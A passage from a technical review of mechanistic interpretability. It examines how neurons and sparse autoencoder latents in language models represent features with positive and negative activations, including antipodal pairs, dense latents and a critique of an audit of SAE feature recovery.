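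The other weak point is the L1 penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* acknowledges that this penalty is uncommon in modern networks and isn't the main reason their bases are privileged. The paper adds noise in the hidden units as another possible cause, which makes the result less dependent on the penalty. An activation function would be the more relevant case, and it could eliminate the benign collisions. With a ReLU on the hidden layer and no bias, a feature with a weight of −1 produces no output, so the model could not reconstruct it and the collision would raise the loss. Two features could still land on the same side of a ReLU neuron by chance if something else distinguished them. The paper suggests that context could do this when the two features never occur in the same setting.

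Other toy models support the broader idea that the course of training affects how many meanings a neuron has. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares networks trained with an L1 penalty on their neurons to a network trained without the penalty, whose biases started with a negative average. The unpenalized network had about as many single-meaning neurons as the best penalized one, and a slightly lower loss. The starting point doesn't affect how good each solution is, so it must have changed which solution training reached.

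In that work the penalty reduced polysemanticity, and Elhage and colleagues also found that an L1 penalty removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the same penalty produces shared units. The penalty concentrates each feature on few units in both cases, but the result depends on how many units are available. When there are too few, the model drops features that aren't worth a unit of their own. When there are plenty and they can be negative, most features get a unit to themselves, and a minority share units in opposite-sign pairs.

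Nobody knows how many features a trained network has, so one can't compare that number with the width. Shi and colleagues conclude that mixed responses alone do not reveal what caused the mixing, and *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights are enough to tell or whether one also needs the training history. It proposes repairing chance pairs by copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. A successful split wouldn't show that the pair had formed by chance, though, because the copy adds a neuron, which would also help a pair that formed because the network had too few. Writing the copy over a neuron that carries no feature would be a fairer test because it would keep the width fixed.

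## What positive and negative activations mean in trained models

Researchers know the features and their values in a toy model because they made the data. They don't have this information for a trained language model, so they usually infer what a neuron represents from the texts that activate it. With most methods, they examine only one end of the neuron's range.

### Labelling by the strongest activations

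Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the passages where the neuron has its highest activations and looking for what they have in common. If the passages all discuss reinforcement learning, they label the neuron "reinforcement learning".

In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the description of GPT-2's neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains their method. GPT-4 received a neuron's top passages as lists of tokens and activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, guessing its activation at each token of a passage from only the description and the text. The description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average score was 0.151.

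The passages used for scoring also come mostly from the top of the activation range. Following earlier work, Choi and colleagues use the 20 passages with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. The random passages lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, but they rarely reveal a second feature.

Suppose a neuron has the value +1 on the 1% of tokens that concern trains, −1 on another 1% that concern cheese, and 0 everywhere else. Given a description that mentions only trains, a perfect simulator predicts 1 for trains and 0 for everything else. On ordinary text, the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activations is about 0.71. On a test set of train passages and a few random ones, the correlation is close to 1 because hardly any of the text concerns cheese. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the neuron has no feature on its negative side.

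The sign of a neuron's activation matters less for GPT-2 than for newer models. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its neurons never output less than about −0.17. The gated neurons in Llama and similar models can have large outputs of either sign.

### A description for each sign

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these neurons are gated, the team collected two sets of passages for each one, those with its most positive activations and those with its most negative. The passages came from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. The team described each sign separately, producing about 917,500 descriptions.

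A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for this task wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign, using 10 to 20 passages for each description. A Llama-based simulator then scored the candidates, and the team kept the highest-scoring one for each sign.

To test the automatic descriptions, the team had a human expert describe 100 randomly chosen neurons, using one randomly chosen sign of each. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The team had trained the simulator on similar automatic descriptions, which could have favoured them, so they repeated the comparison with a simulator not trained this way. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator.

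The published averages combine the two signs. Separate averages would probably be almost equal, because the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, as it was for the sentiment neuron. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the weights that produce x_in and the neuron's output weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the random starting weights favour neither version, there is no reason for positive sides to be easier to describe than negative ones. Comparing the stronger and weaker sides of each neuron would be more useful.

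Choi and colleagues found that a neuron's positive and negative activations often correspond to related concepts. They label one neuron "West/East coast". The passages where its activation is most negative mention Portland, Puget Sound and homes for sale in Kent, Washington. Those where it is most positive mention east-coast breweries and skiing in the eastern Sierra, and include a timestamp with the offset −0500, which is New York time in winter.

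This looks like a single geographical scale, but a few passages from each extreme can't settle whether it is one. If the neuron measured longitude, the eastern Sierra, which is in California, should be towards the western end and Chicago somewhere in the middle. The positive side may instead respond to several uses of "east", while the negative side responds to the Pacific Northwest.

Two descriptions are clearly better than one, but both cover only the extreme activations. Choi and colleagues note that some of the behaviour they want to explain depends on weaker activations, which the descriptions may miss. Each description is also scored separately, so the scores don't show whether the two sides belong to one quantity.

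### What happens below zero

"Negative activation" can refer to several quantities. In a ReLU network, it usually means the value before the ReLU, which later layers never receive. A GELU lets a small part of a negative value through. In a gated neuron, the gate value (x_gate) and the final output can each be negative, with or without the other.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that negative weights in ReLU networks serve to keep a neuron off when an input only resembles its feature. For example, a banana neuron needs something to stop it from responding to a duck's bill. In a test, people could learn to predict a first-layer neuron's lowest-scoring images from its highest-scoring ones, but they could not do this for neurons in later layers.

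Hamblin and colleagues looked for images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. They estimated how much each unit in an earlier layer added to or subtracted from the neuron's activation, then totalled the additions and subtractions separately. For a neuron that detects curves, both totals were near zero when the image was a plain patch of colour. Both were large, and partly cancelled, when the image had a curve in the preferred orientation and an opposing curve elsewhere.

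The same calculation could help with antipodal pairs. If h = French − dogs, h is 0 both for a text with neither feature and for a text with both at full strength. The positive and negative contributions would both be 0 for the first text and both be 1 for the second.

Superposition complicates this test. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks with 6 to 12 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of six features. With 12 neurons, each feature contributed only to its own output. With fewer, it also made both positive and negative contributions to the outputs of unrelated features. Large positive and negative totals that cancel are therefore only a hint that both members of a pair are present.

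In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of each model that differed only in their random starting points. Without using labels, they looked for GELU neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy. Across 100 million tokens, about 1.2% of neurons in GPT2-medium and 4.2% in GPT2-small met their threshold. Before the GELU, these neurons usually had negative values with occasional large positive ones, as one would expect from a one-sided feature that is usually absent.

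The values of the other neurons were usually close to a normal distribution. The two equal tails of such a distribution are weak evidence of two features, because adding up many small, unrelated contributions gives the same shape.

Gurnee and colleagues also use the term "antipodal pair", but for two neurons with nearly opposite output weights (a cosine of −0.886). Raising the activation of the first usually made the model less certain about the next token, though in some cases it had the opposite effect. Raising the activation of the second made the model more certain. Having two neurons is useful because a single GELU neuron cannot write large amounts in both directions along the same output axis. In the toy models, by contrast, an antipodal pair is two features at opposite ends of one dimension.

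### Removing only the negative values

The best causal evidence that negative values matter comes from Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They rescaled each neuron's pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter its activation function, to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured how far their distribution was from normal. In each layer of three gated models, they took the 1% of neurons furthest from normal and replaced their negative pre-activations with zero.

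One control made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The other changed enough of the most normal-looking neurons to make the model's general prediction of text equally bad, which took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

The team then tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy on two sets of pairs: BLiMP, which covers many kinds of grammatical rule, and TSE, which focuses on three.

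| Model | Test | No change | Least normal 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

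The intervention lowers TSE accuracy almost to chance in Llama and Mistral. On eight tests of other abilities, the matched control harmed Llama more, raising the error by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the intervention. The special link to grammar is weaker in Qwen, where the grammar losses were smaller and the intervention and control did about equal harm on the other tests.

The experiment shows that the models rely on the small outputs of neurons whose gates are nearly closed. It doesn't directly show what a negative output means, because it changes the gate value. Swish gives 0 for an input of 0, so replacing a negative gate value with zero sets the neuron's output to zero. The original output could have been positive or negative, depending on the sign of x_in.

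The sign of those small outputs matters too. When Kong and colleagues kept the size of the Swish function's negative values but reversed their sign in 2% of neurons, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Removing the positive values did more harm than removing the negative ones, which suggests that the positive values carry most of the information.

The team also examined a GELU neuron in Pythia 1.4B that gives very different values to similar inputs, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs of tokens, both values were negative. The GELU can preserve part of this difference because it turns a moderately negative value into about −0.17 and a very negative one into almost 0. A GELU neuron can therefore make a simple distinction using only negative values, but this is not an antipodal pair because both groups of tokens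 lie on the same side of zero.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) supports the view that nearly closed gates matter. It measures how much a feed-forward layer cancels what the previous one added to the residual stream. Across the gated models tested, 71% to 140% of this damping came from neurons with closed gates that would strengthen their input if the gates were open. The share can exceed 100% because neurons of the same kind counteract the damping when their gates are open. This is a collective effect, so it gives no reason to look for a separate concept on the negative side of each neuron.

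### Strong and weak sides

Gerstner and Schütze examined the outputs of gated neurons in six case studies from OLMo-7B. They recorded each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations on 20 million tokens. The table lists the word whose prediction each neuron mainly affects.

| Neuron | Word | Strongest positive output | Strongest negative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 13.75 | −2.25 |
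| 28.9766 | well | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | these | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | there | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | when | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31.9634 | again | 5.12 | −3.48 |

In four of the six neurons, the largest activation on the stronger side is at least five times the size of the largest on the weaker side. Gerstner and Schütze found that the stronger side was often easier to interpret. They chose neurons with a clear effect on particular words, all from the last few layers, so the proportion may differ in other neurons. The "when" neuron is strongest on its negative side, so a list of its most positive activations would describe the less important half of its behaviour.

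The "again" neuron promotes "again" when its activation is negative. The contexts with the most negative activations had no obvious connection to the word, but some weaker negative activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". Examining only the strongest positive and negative activations would have missed this connection.

Gerstner and Schütze studied 12 models and found that most neurons' gate weights were nearly perpendicular to their x_in weights. A strong output of either sign requires an open gate, so a neuron's strongest positive and negative activations share that condition but differ in the sign of x_in. This may be why Transluce found that the two sides of a neuron are often related. For example, the gate of the "West/East coast" neuron could respond to American places in general, while x_in determines the sign of the output.

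A neuron can also hold more than two concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B into several components, including ones for time expressions, negation and programming terms. For each component, a language model wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones. The matching sentences produced higher peak activations than the neutral ones for the four components shown, which were chosen as examples that passed the test.

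None of these studies counts the antipodal pairs among the neurons of a trained model. Transluce's descriptions would be a good starting point for counting them, but a neuron with two good descriptions could store either an antipodal pair or a single bipolar feature.

### Deciding what a neuron holds

At least three explanations could account for a neuron that has both positive and negative activations. The table lists what each predicts.

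| Check | One-sided feature with noise | Bipolar feature | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | One side has a theme | Both sides have a theme | Both sides have a theme |
| Weak activations | Weak cases of one feature, and noise | Intermediate degrees of one quantity | Weak cases of two separate features |
| Inputs with both themes | No cancellation | The result is a fair summary | The features cancel and information is lost |
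| Removing one sign | Only one side matters | Both sides matter | Both sides matter |
| Later neurons | Use one side | Use the value as a scale | Use the two sides for separate purposes |

As a hypothetical example, we rescale a gated neuron's activations to run from about −1 to +1. We want to know whether the neuron represents feature A with positive activations and feature B with negative ones, and if so, whether the two features are separate.

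The first step is to choose a baseline. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of individual dimensions in Gemma-2-2B for four kinds of news. Two of the three dimensions shown from the original model had activations far above zero for every kind, so zero would be a poor baseline for them. Our invented neuron has a median activation of 0.02 on random text, so zero is a suitable baseline for it.

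The 50 passages with the unit's highest activations are about trains, and the 50 with the lowest are about cheese. To check these themes, we write a description of each group from half of its passages. Someone who cannot see the activations then uses the description to pick out the other half from among random passages. This works for both groups. On texts about neither subject, the activations stay between −0.05 and 0.05, so values near −1 are not noise. If the lowest activation had been −0.05 and the lowest passages had nothing in common, we could have concluded that the feature was one-sided.

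We read passages with activations between 0.2 and 0.4, which mention trains in passing, and between −0.4 and −0.2, which mention cheese in passing. Passages with activations near zero are about neither. We saw no sign of a quantity that changes gradually from trains to cheese, as there would be if the unit represented sentiment or temperature.

We now need labels for trains and cheese that don't depend on the neuron, for example from a keyword search checked by a reader. Out of 100,000 passages, 2,000 mention trains and 1,000 mention cheese. If the subjects are independent, we expect 2,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 20 passages to mention both, and we find 20. We can use these 20 passages to test what happens when the two subjects occur together.

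A passage about trains gives an activation of 1, and a sentence about cheese gives −0.4. Adding the sentence to the passage lowers the activation to 0.6. A passage with the train feature at 0.6 and no cheese would also give 0.6, as would one with the train feature at 0.8 and the cheese feature at 0.2. Someone who sees only the activation therefore cannot tell which passage produced it.

How much this matters depends on the data. Suppose the neuron computes A − B, and each feature, when present, takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows how many passages should give an activation between 0.55 and 0.65.

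| Passage mentions | Passages | Share in this range | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains only | 1,980 | 10% | 198 |
| Both | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |

In ordinary text, a passage with an activation of about 0.6 therefore has only a 0.4% chance of also mentioning cheese. But in a collection of restaurant-car reviews where half the train passages also mention cheese, the chance rises to 4/(10 + 4), or 29%. Fereidouni and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate which concept produced an activation, but they assume that all concepts are equally common. That assumption would give 29% for ordinary text as well, so using the real frequencies is better.

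The simplest check for a single passage is to remove the sentence about cheese. If the activation rises from 0.6 to 1, the sentence was cancelling part of A's contribution. If nothing in the passage concerns cheese, A's value is more likely to be 0.6.

**The rest of the layer.** Other neurons may already distinguish the two cases. Suppose that a second neuron also responds to both features, so that A has the direction (1, 0.8) and B has the direction (−1, 0.8). The combinations then give different activations:

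- A at 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.48).
- A at 1 and B at 0.4 give (0.6, 1.12).

The cosine between these directions is only −0.22, so the features are not an antipodal pair, even though the first neuron represents them with opposite signs. If the directions were (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the cosine would be −0.98. The second neuron's activation would be 0.06 in one case and 0.14 in the other, a difference that noise could easily hide. For our example, we measure the average change in the whole layer when each subject is present, and the cosine between the two changes is −0.98.

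We can adapt the design of Kong and colleagues to remove one sign at a time from the neuron's output. Replacing negative outputs with zero makes the model worse at predicting passages about cheese but not those about trains. Replacing positive outputs with zero does the reverse. The same changes to random neurons have no such effect. These results rule out a one-sided feature with noise, but a bipolar feature could also produce them.

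Setting a neuron to a range of values doesn't by itself show whether its positive and negative activations represent two separate features, because the two signs have opposite direct effects either way. Any evidence of two features has to come from how later neurons respond.

**The output weights.** Researchers often study output weights by calculating which words they make more or less likely. Here, positive activations favour "station" and negative ones favour "cheddar". But Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that favour one group of words and suppress another with positive activations alone, including one that favours tokens beginning with a space and suppresses those that don't. Finding two opposing groups of words in the output weights therefore doesn't establish a pair. Finding no affected words isn't conclusive either, because the neuron that made GPT-2 less certain had almost no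 effect on the relative scores of words.

We learn more from the later neurons whose input weights are most similar to our neuron's output weights, or to their negative. One of these later neurons has a gate that opens when our neuron is positive, and silencing that later neuron harms only predictions about trains. Another has a gate that opens when our neuron is negative, and silencing it harms only predictions about cheese. If our neuron represented a bipolar feature, we would expect at least some later neurons to respond to its whole range, so that a small change in its activation has a similar effect on both sides of zero.

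Together, the checks make an antipodal pair the best explanation for this neuron, though no single check is decisive. There are no intermediate degrees between the two features, they lose information when they cancel, their directions in the layer are nearly opposite, and later neurons use them separately. If A and B had been "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", there would have been no mixed passages, and the later neurons might have used two thresholds, so the question could have remained open.

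The full procedure is too slow to apply to all 458,752 neurons in Llama, but a random sample would be enough for a first estimate. If 10 out of 200 randomly chosen neurons held antipodal pairs, the estimate for the whole model would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

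## Sparse autoencoders that record only positive values

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations and study its latents instead of checking neurons one at a time. In most SAEs, a latent can be zero or positive but never negative, so one latent can't hold two features at opposite signs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

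f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction. The reconstruction is the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector b_dec. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions. Training lowers the reconstruction error while allowing only a few latents to be active on each input.

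The function σ turns negative values into zero. The simplest version is a ReLU, combined with an L1 penalty that keeps most latents off. JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a learned threshold. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it controls the number of active latents directly. If the encoder computes 2.0, 0.7, −0.3, 1.1 and −3.0 for five latents and k is 2, TopK keeps 2.0 and 1.1. It discards −3.0 because that is the smallest value, even though it is the furthest from zero. A ReLU usually follows, to zero any negative values that TopK keeps when fewer than k values are positive.

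### Why one axis takes two latents

Suppose the activations vary along a single direction u, so that x = t·u, where t can be positive or negative. A latent with the decoder direction u can't reproduce a negative t, so, as with ReLU neurons that rest at zero, keeping both signs takes two:

t·u = ReLU(t)·u + ReLU(−t)·(−u).

Only one of the two latents is active at a time, so under TopK the axis uses at most one of the k places on any input. The split requires only one extra latent.

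A single latent can cover the whole axis only if the baseline is at one end of t's range. For example, if t never falls below −1, the decoder's constant can be −u and the latent can hold t + 1. But the latent is then active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out whether one latent or two is better for an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. If the penalty is small, both solutions reconstruct the data almost exactly, so the one with the lower average activation is better. The total activation is t's distance from the baseline, which is smallest on average when the baseline is the median. Two latents allow the baseline to be anywhere in the range, so one is enough only if the median is at an end, meaning that t equals that extreme at least half the time. Otherwise the best solution has two latents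 with opposite decoder directions, and adding more doesn't improve it.

Suppose French and dogs are on/off features with p = 0.05, stored as h = French − dogs. The value of h is +1 on 4.75% of texts, −1 on another 4.75%, and 0 on the rest. A single latent with its baseline at −1 would have an average activation of 1, while two latents with a baseline of 0 would have a combined average of 0.095. The SAE should therefore give each feature its own latent. It should also split a sentiment axis into one latent for praise and one for complaint, so we can't tell from two latents with opposite decoder directions whether the model holds an antipodal pair or a bipolar feature.

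Small experiments are consistent with the theory. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, the shape that two antipodal pairs at right angles produce when one feature is active at a time. Only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. Wieciech and colleagues generated pairs of opposite features that never occurred together. An SAE with two non-negative latents per pair learned one decoder direction for each feature.

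### Opposite latents in language models

SAEs trained on language models regularly contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, often between 10% and 50%. They are hard to interpret, and many researchers suspected they were a fault of training. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes a penalty to remove them. One reader objected that they might be the axes of dense subspaces that the model uses. In that case, splitting up the latents could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features.

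Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents typically come in nearly opposite pairs. Another workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the two latents of a pair are never active together. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, where they call such latents antipodal pairs. "Opposite latents" is a clearer term, because the two latents may or may not correspond to two separate features.

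Sun and colleagues count a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To measure pairing, they compare each latent i with every other latent j, multiply the cosine between their encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, and take the highest product:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(encᵢ, encⱼ) · cos(decᵢ, decⱼ).

If both cosines are −0.95, the product is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, because the product of two positive cosines is positive too. Sun and colleagues checked the cosines separately and found that the score approached 1 only when both were close to −1.

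Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend held for JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders and for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Dorrell's argument also explains why no latent is active on more than about 50% of tokens. If the baseline is the median, at most half of the inputs can fall on either side of it.

The score rises with how often a latent is active, so it is mainly dense latents that have close opposites. If language models stored most of their rare features in exact antipodal pairs, we would expect many rare latents to have close opposites too. This pattern is some evidence against such pairs being common in the residual stream, though SAEs don't always recover a model's features. The toy models would also predict it if a layer has far more features than twice its dimensions, because antipodal pairs at right angles can hold only two features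 per dimension.

### What the dense latents encode

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's topics is current | Over 75% of steered changes go the intended way |
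| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in these directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
| Principal component | The main direction of variation in the layer | Cosine above 0.75 |

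Several of these look like one quantity that the SAE has split in two. Position in a sentence is a single number, so a latent for early tokens and another for late ones would be two halves of the same scale. In layer 25, two opposite latents form an axis that closely tracks the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing this axis lowered the entropy, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling of the residual stream fixed. This suggests that the model uses the axis to control its confidence through that rescaling.

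The context-binding latents are closer to two features on one axis, but the features change from text to text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on a search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the output by having the model continue a text three times: once without interference, once with a push towards the first latent, and once with a push towards the second. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages that activated the first latent or those that activated the second. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in verdict were in the intended direction. For the eleven strongest pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases as unclear when the comparison passages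 came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such an axis may be a register for the topic under discussion. If so, the label "casinos" would fit one text but not the next, even though the latent has a clear meaning in both. They can't rule out that each latent stands for a general property that is hard to name.

Not every dense latent has an opposite. The alphabet latents, which make up a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25, have a wide range of pairing scores. The six kinds together account for less than half of the dense latents.

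### Whether training creates them

In the main test of whether dense latents are an artefact, Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer-25 SAE from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

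These results make it likely that the dense activity comes from the language model. They don't show that the model treats the two halves of an axis separately, because an SAE with non-negative latents would split any dense axis. The axes may also be partly arbitrary. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues accept that their latents may span the model's dense features without lining up with them, and suspect that some of the latents are only noisy mixtures of sparse features.

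### An audit with known features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether latents respond to the features they appear to match. It uses the toy model of 2022, where the features are known.

Bal first repeated the phase diagram with 20 hidden dimensions, up to 160 equally important features, and three training runs per setting. As in the original, features shared dimensions once they were sparse enough. With 40 features, 74% shared at p = 0.7. With 80 or 160 features, the shift to sharing came at around p = 0.4.

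An early experiment with 20 features and 20 dimensions had room for each feature to get its own dimension, but about 8% appeared to share at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01. The cause was too little training. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its weights change slowly. After 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, all the sharing disappeared. Antipodal pairs among very sparse features may therefore also disappear with further training, which is a reason to check before counting them.

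The replication's dimensionality scores also need care, because Bal's formula omits a rescaling step that the original formula includes. An ignored feature can therefore score 1, as if it had a whole dimension. This is probably why the results list all 160 features as having their own dimension at p = 1, although there are only 20. The omission also affects a supposedly separate regime of "diffuse sharing" at p = 0.01, where features scored about 0.08 and had a squared length of about 1.4. The original formula would give about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally.

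For the main experiment, Bal trained a toy model with 32 features in eight dimensions at p = 0.05, making each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before. The model represented 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's hidden activations, matched each feature to the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with it, and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90.

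The TopK autoencoder with k = 4 recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about as many active latents recovered 77% of them on average. The penalty also made its activations too small. When Bal readjusted the activations to give the best reconstruction, they rose by 22.5% on average, while the TopK autoencoder's hardly changed.

A good match doesn't guarantee that the latent responds to the feature. In a later run with k = 4, Bal presented each feature alone on 500 inputs and recorded whether its matched latent was active. Two of the 22 features never activated their matched latents, although the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998 in absolute value. Both belonged to antipodal pairs, feature 8 with feature 1 (cosine −0.9998) and feature 5 with feature 0 (−0.9999). The matching had assigned the same latent to both members of each pair. Latent 78, for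 example, was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

### Why steering works and ablation doesn't

Let u be the decoder direction of latent 78, which is almost exactly the direction of feature 1. If feature 8 has the value 0.8, the hidden activation is about −0.8u. The encoder computes a negative value for latent 78, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Ablation sets the latent to zero, but it is already zero, so the output stays the same.

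Steering sets the latent to a chosen value on inputs that don't contain the feature. A value of +1 adds u to the reconstruction, which pushes the readout of feature 8 below zero, where the toy model's output ReLU removes the change. A value of −1 adds −u, the direction of feature 8, so the readout rises. Bal measured this rise at about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The first version of the steering code always used +1, a mistake found in testing.

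Bal concludes that one can steer such a feature through its latent but can't monitor it that way. But the steering result adds little evidence beyond the cosine. The decoder is linear, so subtracting a vector that points away from feature 8 necessarily raises feature 8. The encoder can never produce the value −1 by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the SAE uses latent 78 for both features.

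### What rebuilds the second feature

Bal takes the shared matches to mean that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis, but then no latent would reconstruct feature 8. With p = 0.05, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a direction of length about 1, leaving out one feature would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the average squared error. The total error of the k = 4 autoencoders in the earlier runs was about 0.011. Unless the later autoencoder's error was much higher, it must have reconstructed both feature 5 and feature 8 fairly well.

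The decoder's constant can't represent feature 8, because it is the same for every input. Latent 78 can't represent it by dropping from a positive resting value either, since it would then still be active when feature 8 was weak. Other latents must therefore be active for feature 8, but the audit examined only the matched one.

The matching rule could easily have missed a suitable latent. Suppose features 1 and 8 are exact opposites, and the SAE has a latent A for feature 1, with a cosine of 0.9999, and a latent B for feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9995. The features' cosines with the two latents are then as follows.

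| Feature | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Unsigned match | Signed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | −0.9995 | A | A |
| 8 | −0.9999 | 0.9995 | A | B |

The unsigned rule matches feature 8 to A, which never fires for it, even though B records it almost perfectly. In any exact antipodal pair, the two features' cosines with each latent are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the rule always matches both features to the same latent. Such a collision is therefore not evidence that the second feature lacks a latent.

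A third antipodal pair in the same toy model, features 2 and 4, suggests that the k = 4 autoencoder did have separate latents. Each feature matched a latent that fired for it, and a latent that responds to one side of an axis normally does not fire on the other, so the two matches were probably different latents. In a second autoencoder, with k = 13, both features matched the same latent, which did not fire for one of them.

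Several latents together could also have rebuilt feature 8. The k = 4 autoencoder had four active latents per input, while an average input contained only 1.6 features. Two latents with decoder directions 30° to either side of feature 8 would reproduce it at full strength if each had a value of about 0.58. Repeating the matching with signed cosines and listing every latent that is active for feature 8 would show whether this happened, but Bal reports neither check.

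The unsigned rule therefore best explains the two silent matches. They don't show that SAEs with non-negative latents lose half of every antipodal pair. Anyone who wants to monitor a feature should still follow Bal's advice to keep the sign of the match and confirm that the latent fires when the feature is present.

### The weaker autoencoder and GPT-2

The preprint's abstract reports a much higher figure, with silent latents for up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar in a degraded SAE. This figure comes from an early run with k = 13, in which 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of those 17 matches had passed the bar. In the later run, 18 of the 22 features passed, and three of those 18 had silent latents, all because of antipodal pairs. The average recovery rate with k = 13 had been 11% in the earlier runs, so it changed a great deal when Bal altered the code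 to make training repeatable. The later audit used only one training run for each autoencoder, which is too few to tell how typical its counts are.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, using eight sentences that contained each concept and eight that didn't. The concept's direction was the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Because these directions are only estimates, Bal lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.50, but only seven of the 83 concepts passed. One of the seven had a latent that never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matched concepts with such a latent could be from under 1% to about 58%.

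A latent in GPT-2 may also be silent for reasons other than an antipodal pair. One is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be silent on "short" if another latent already represents that word.

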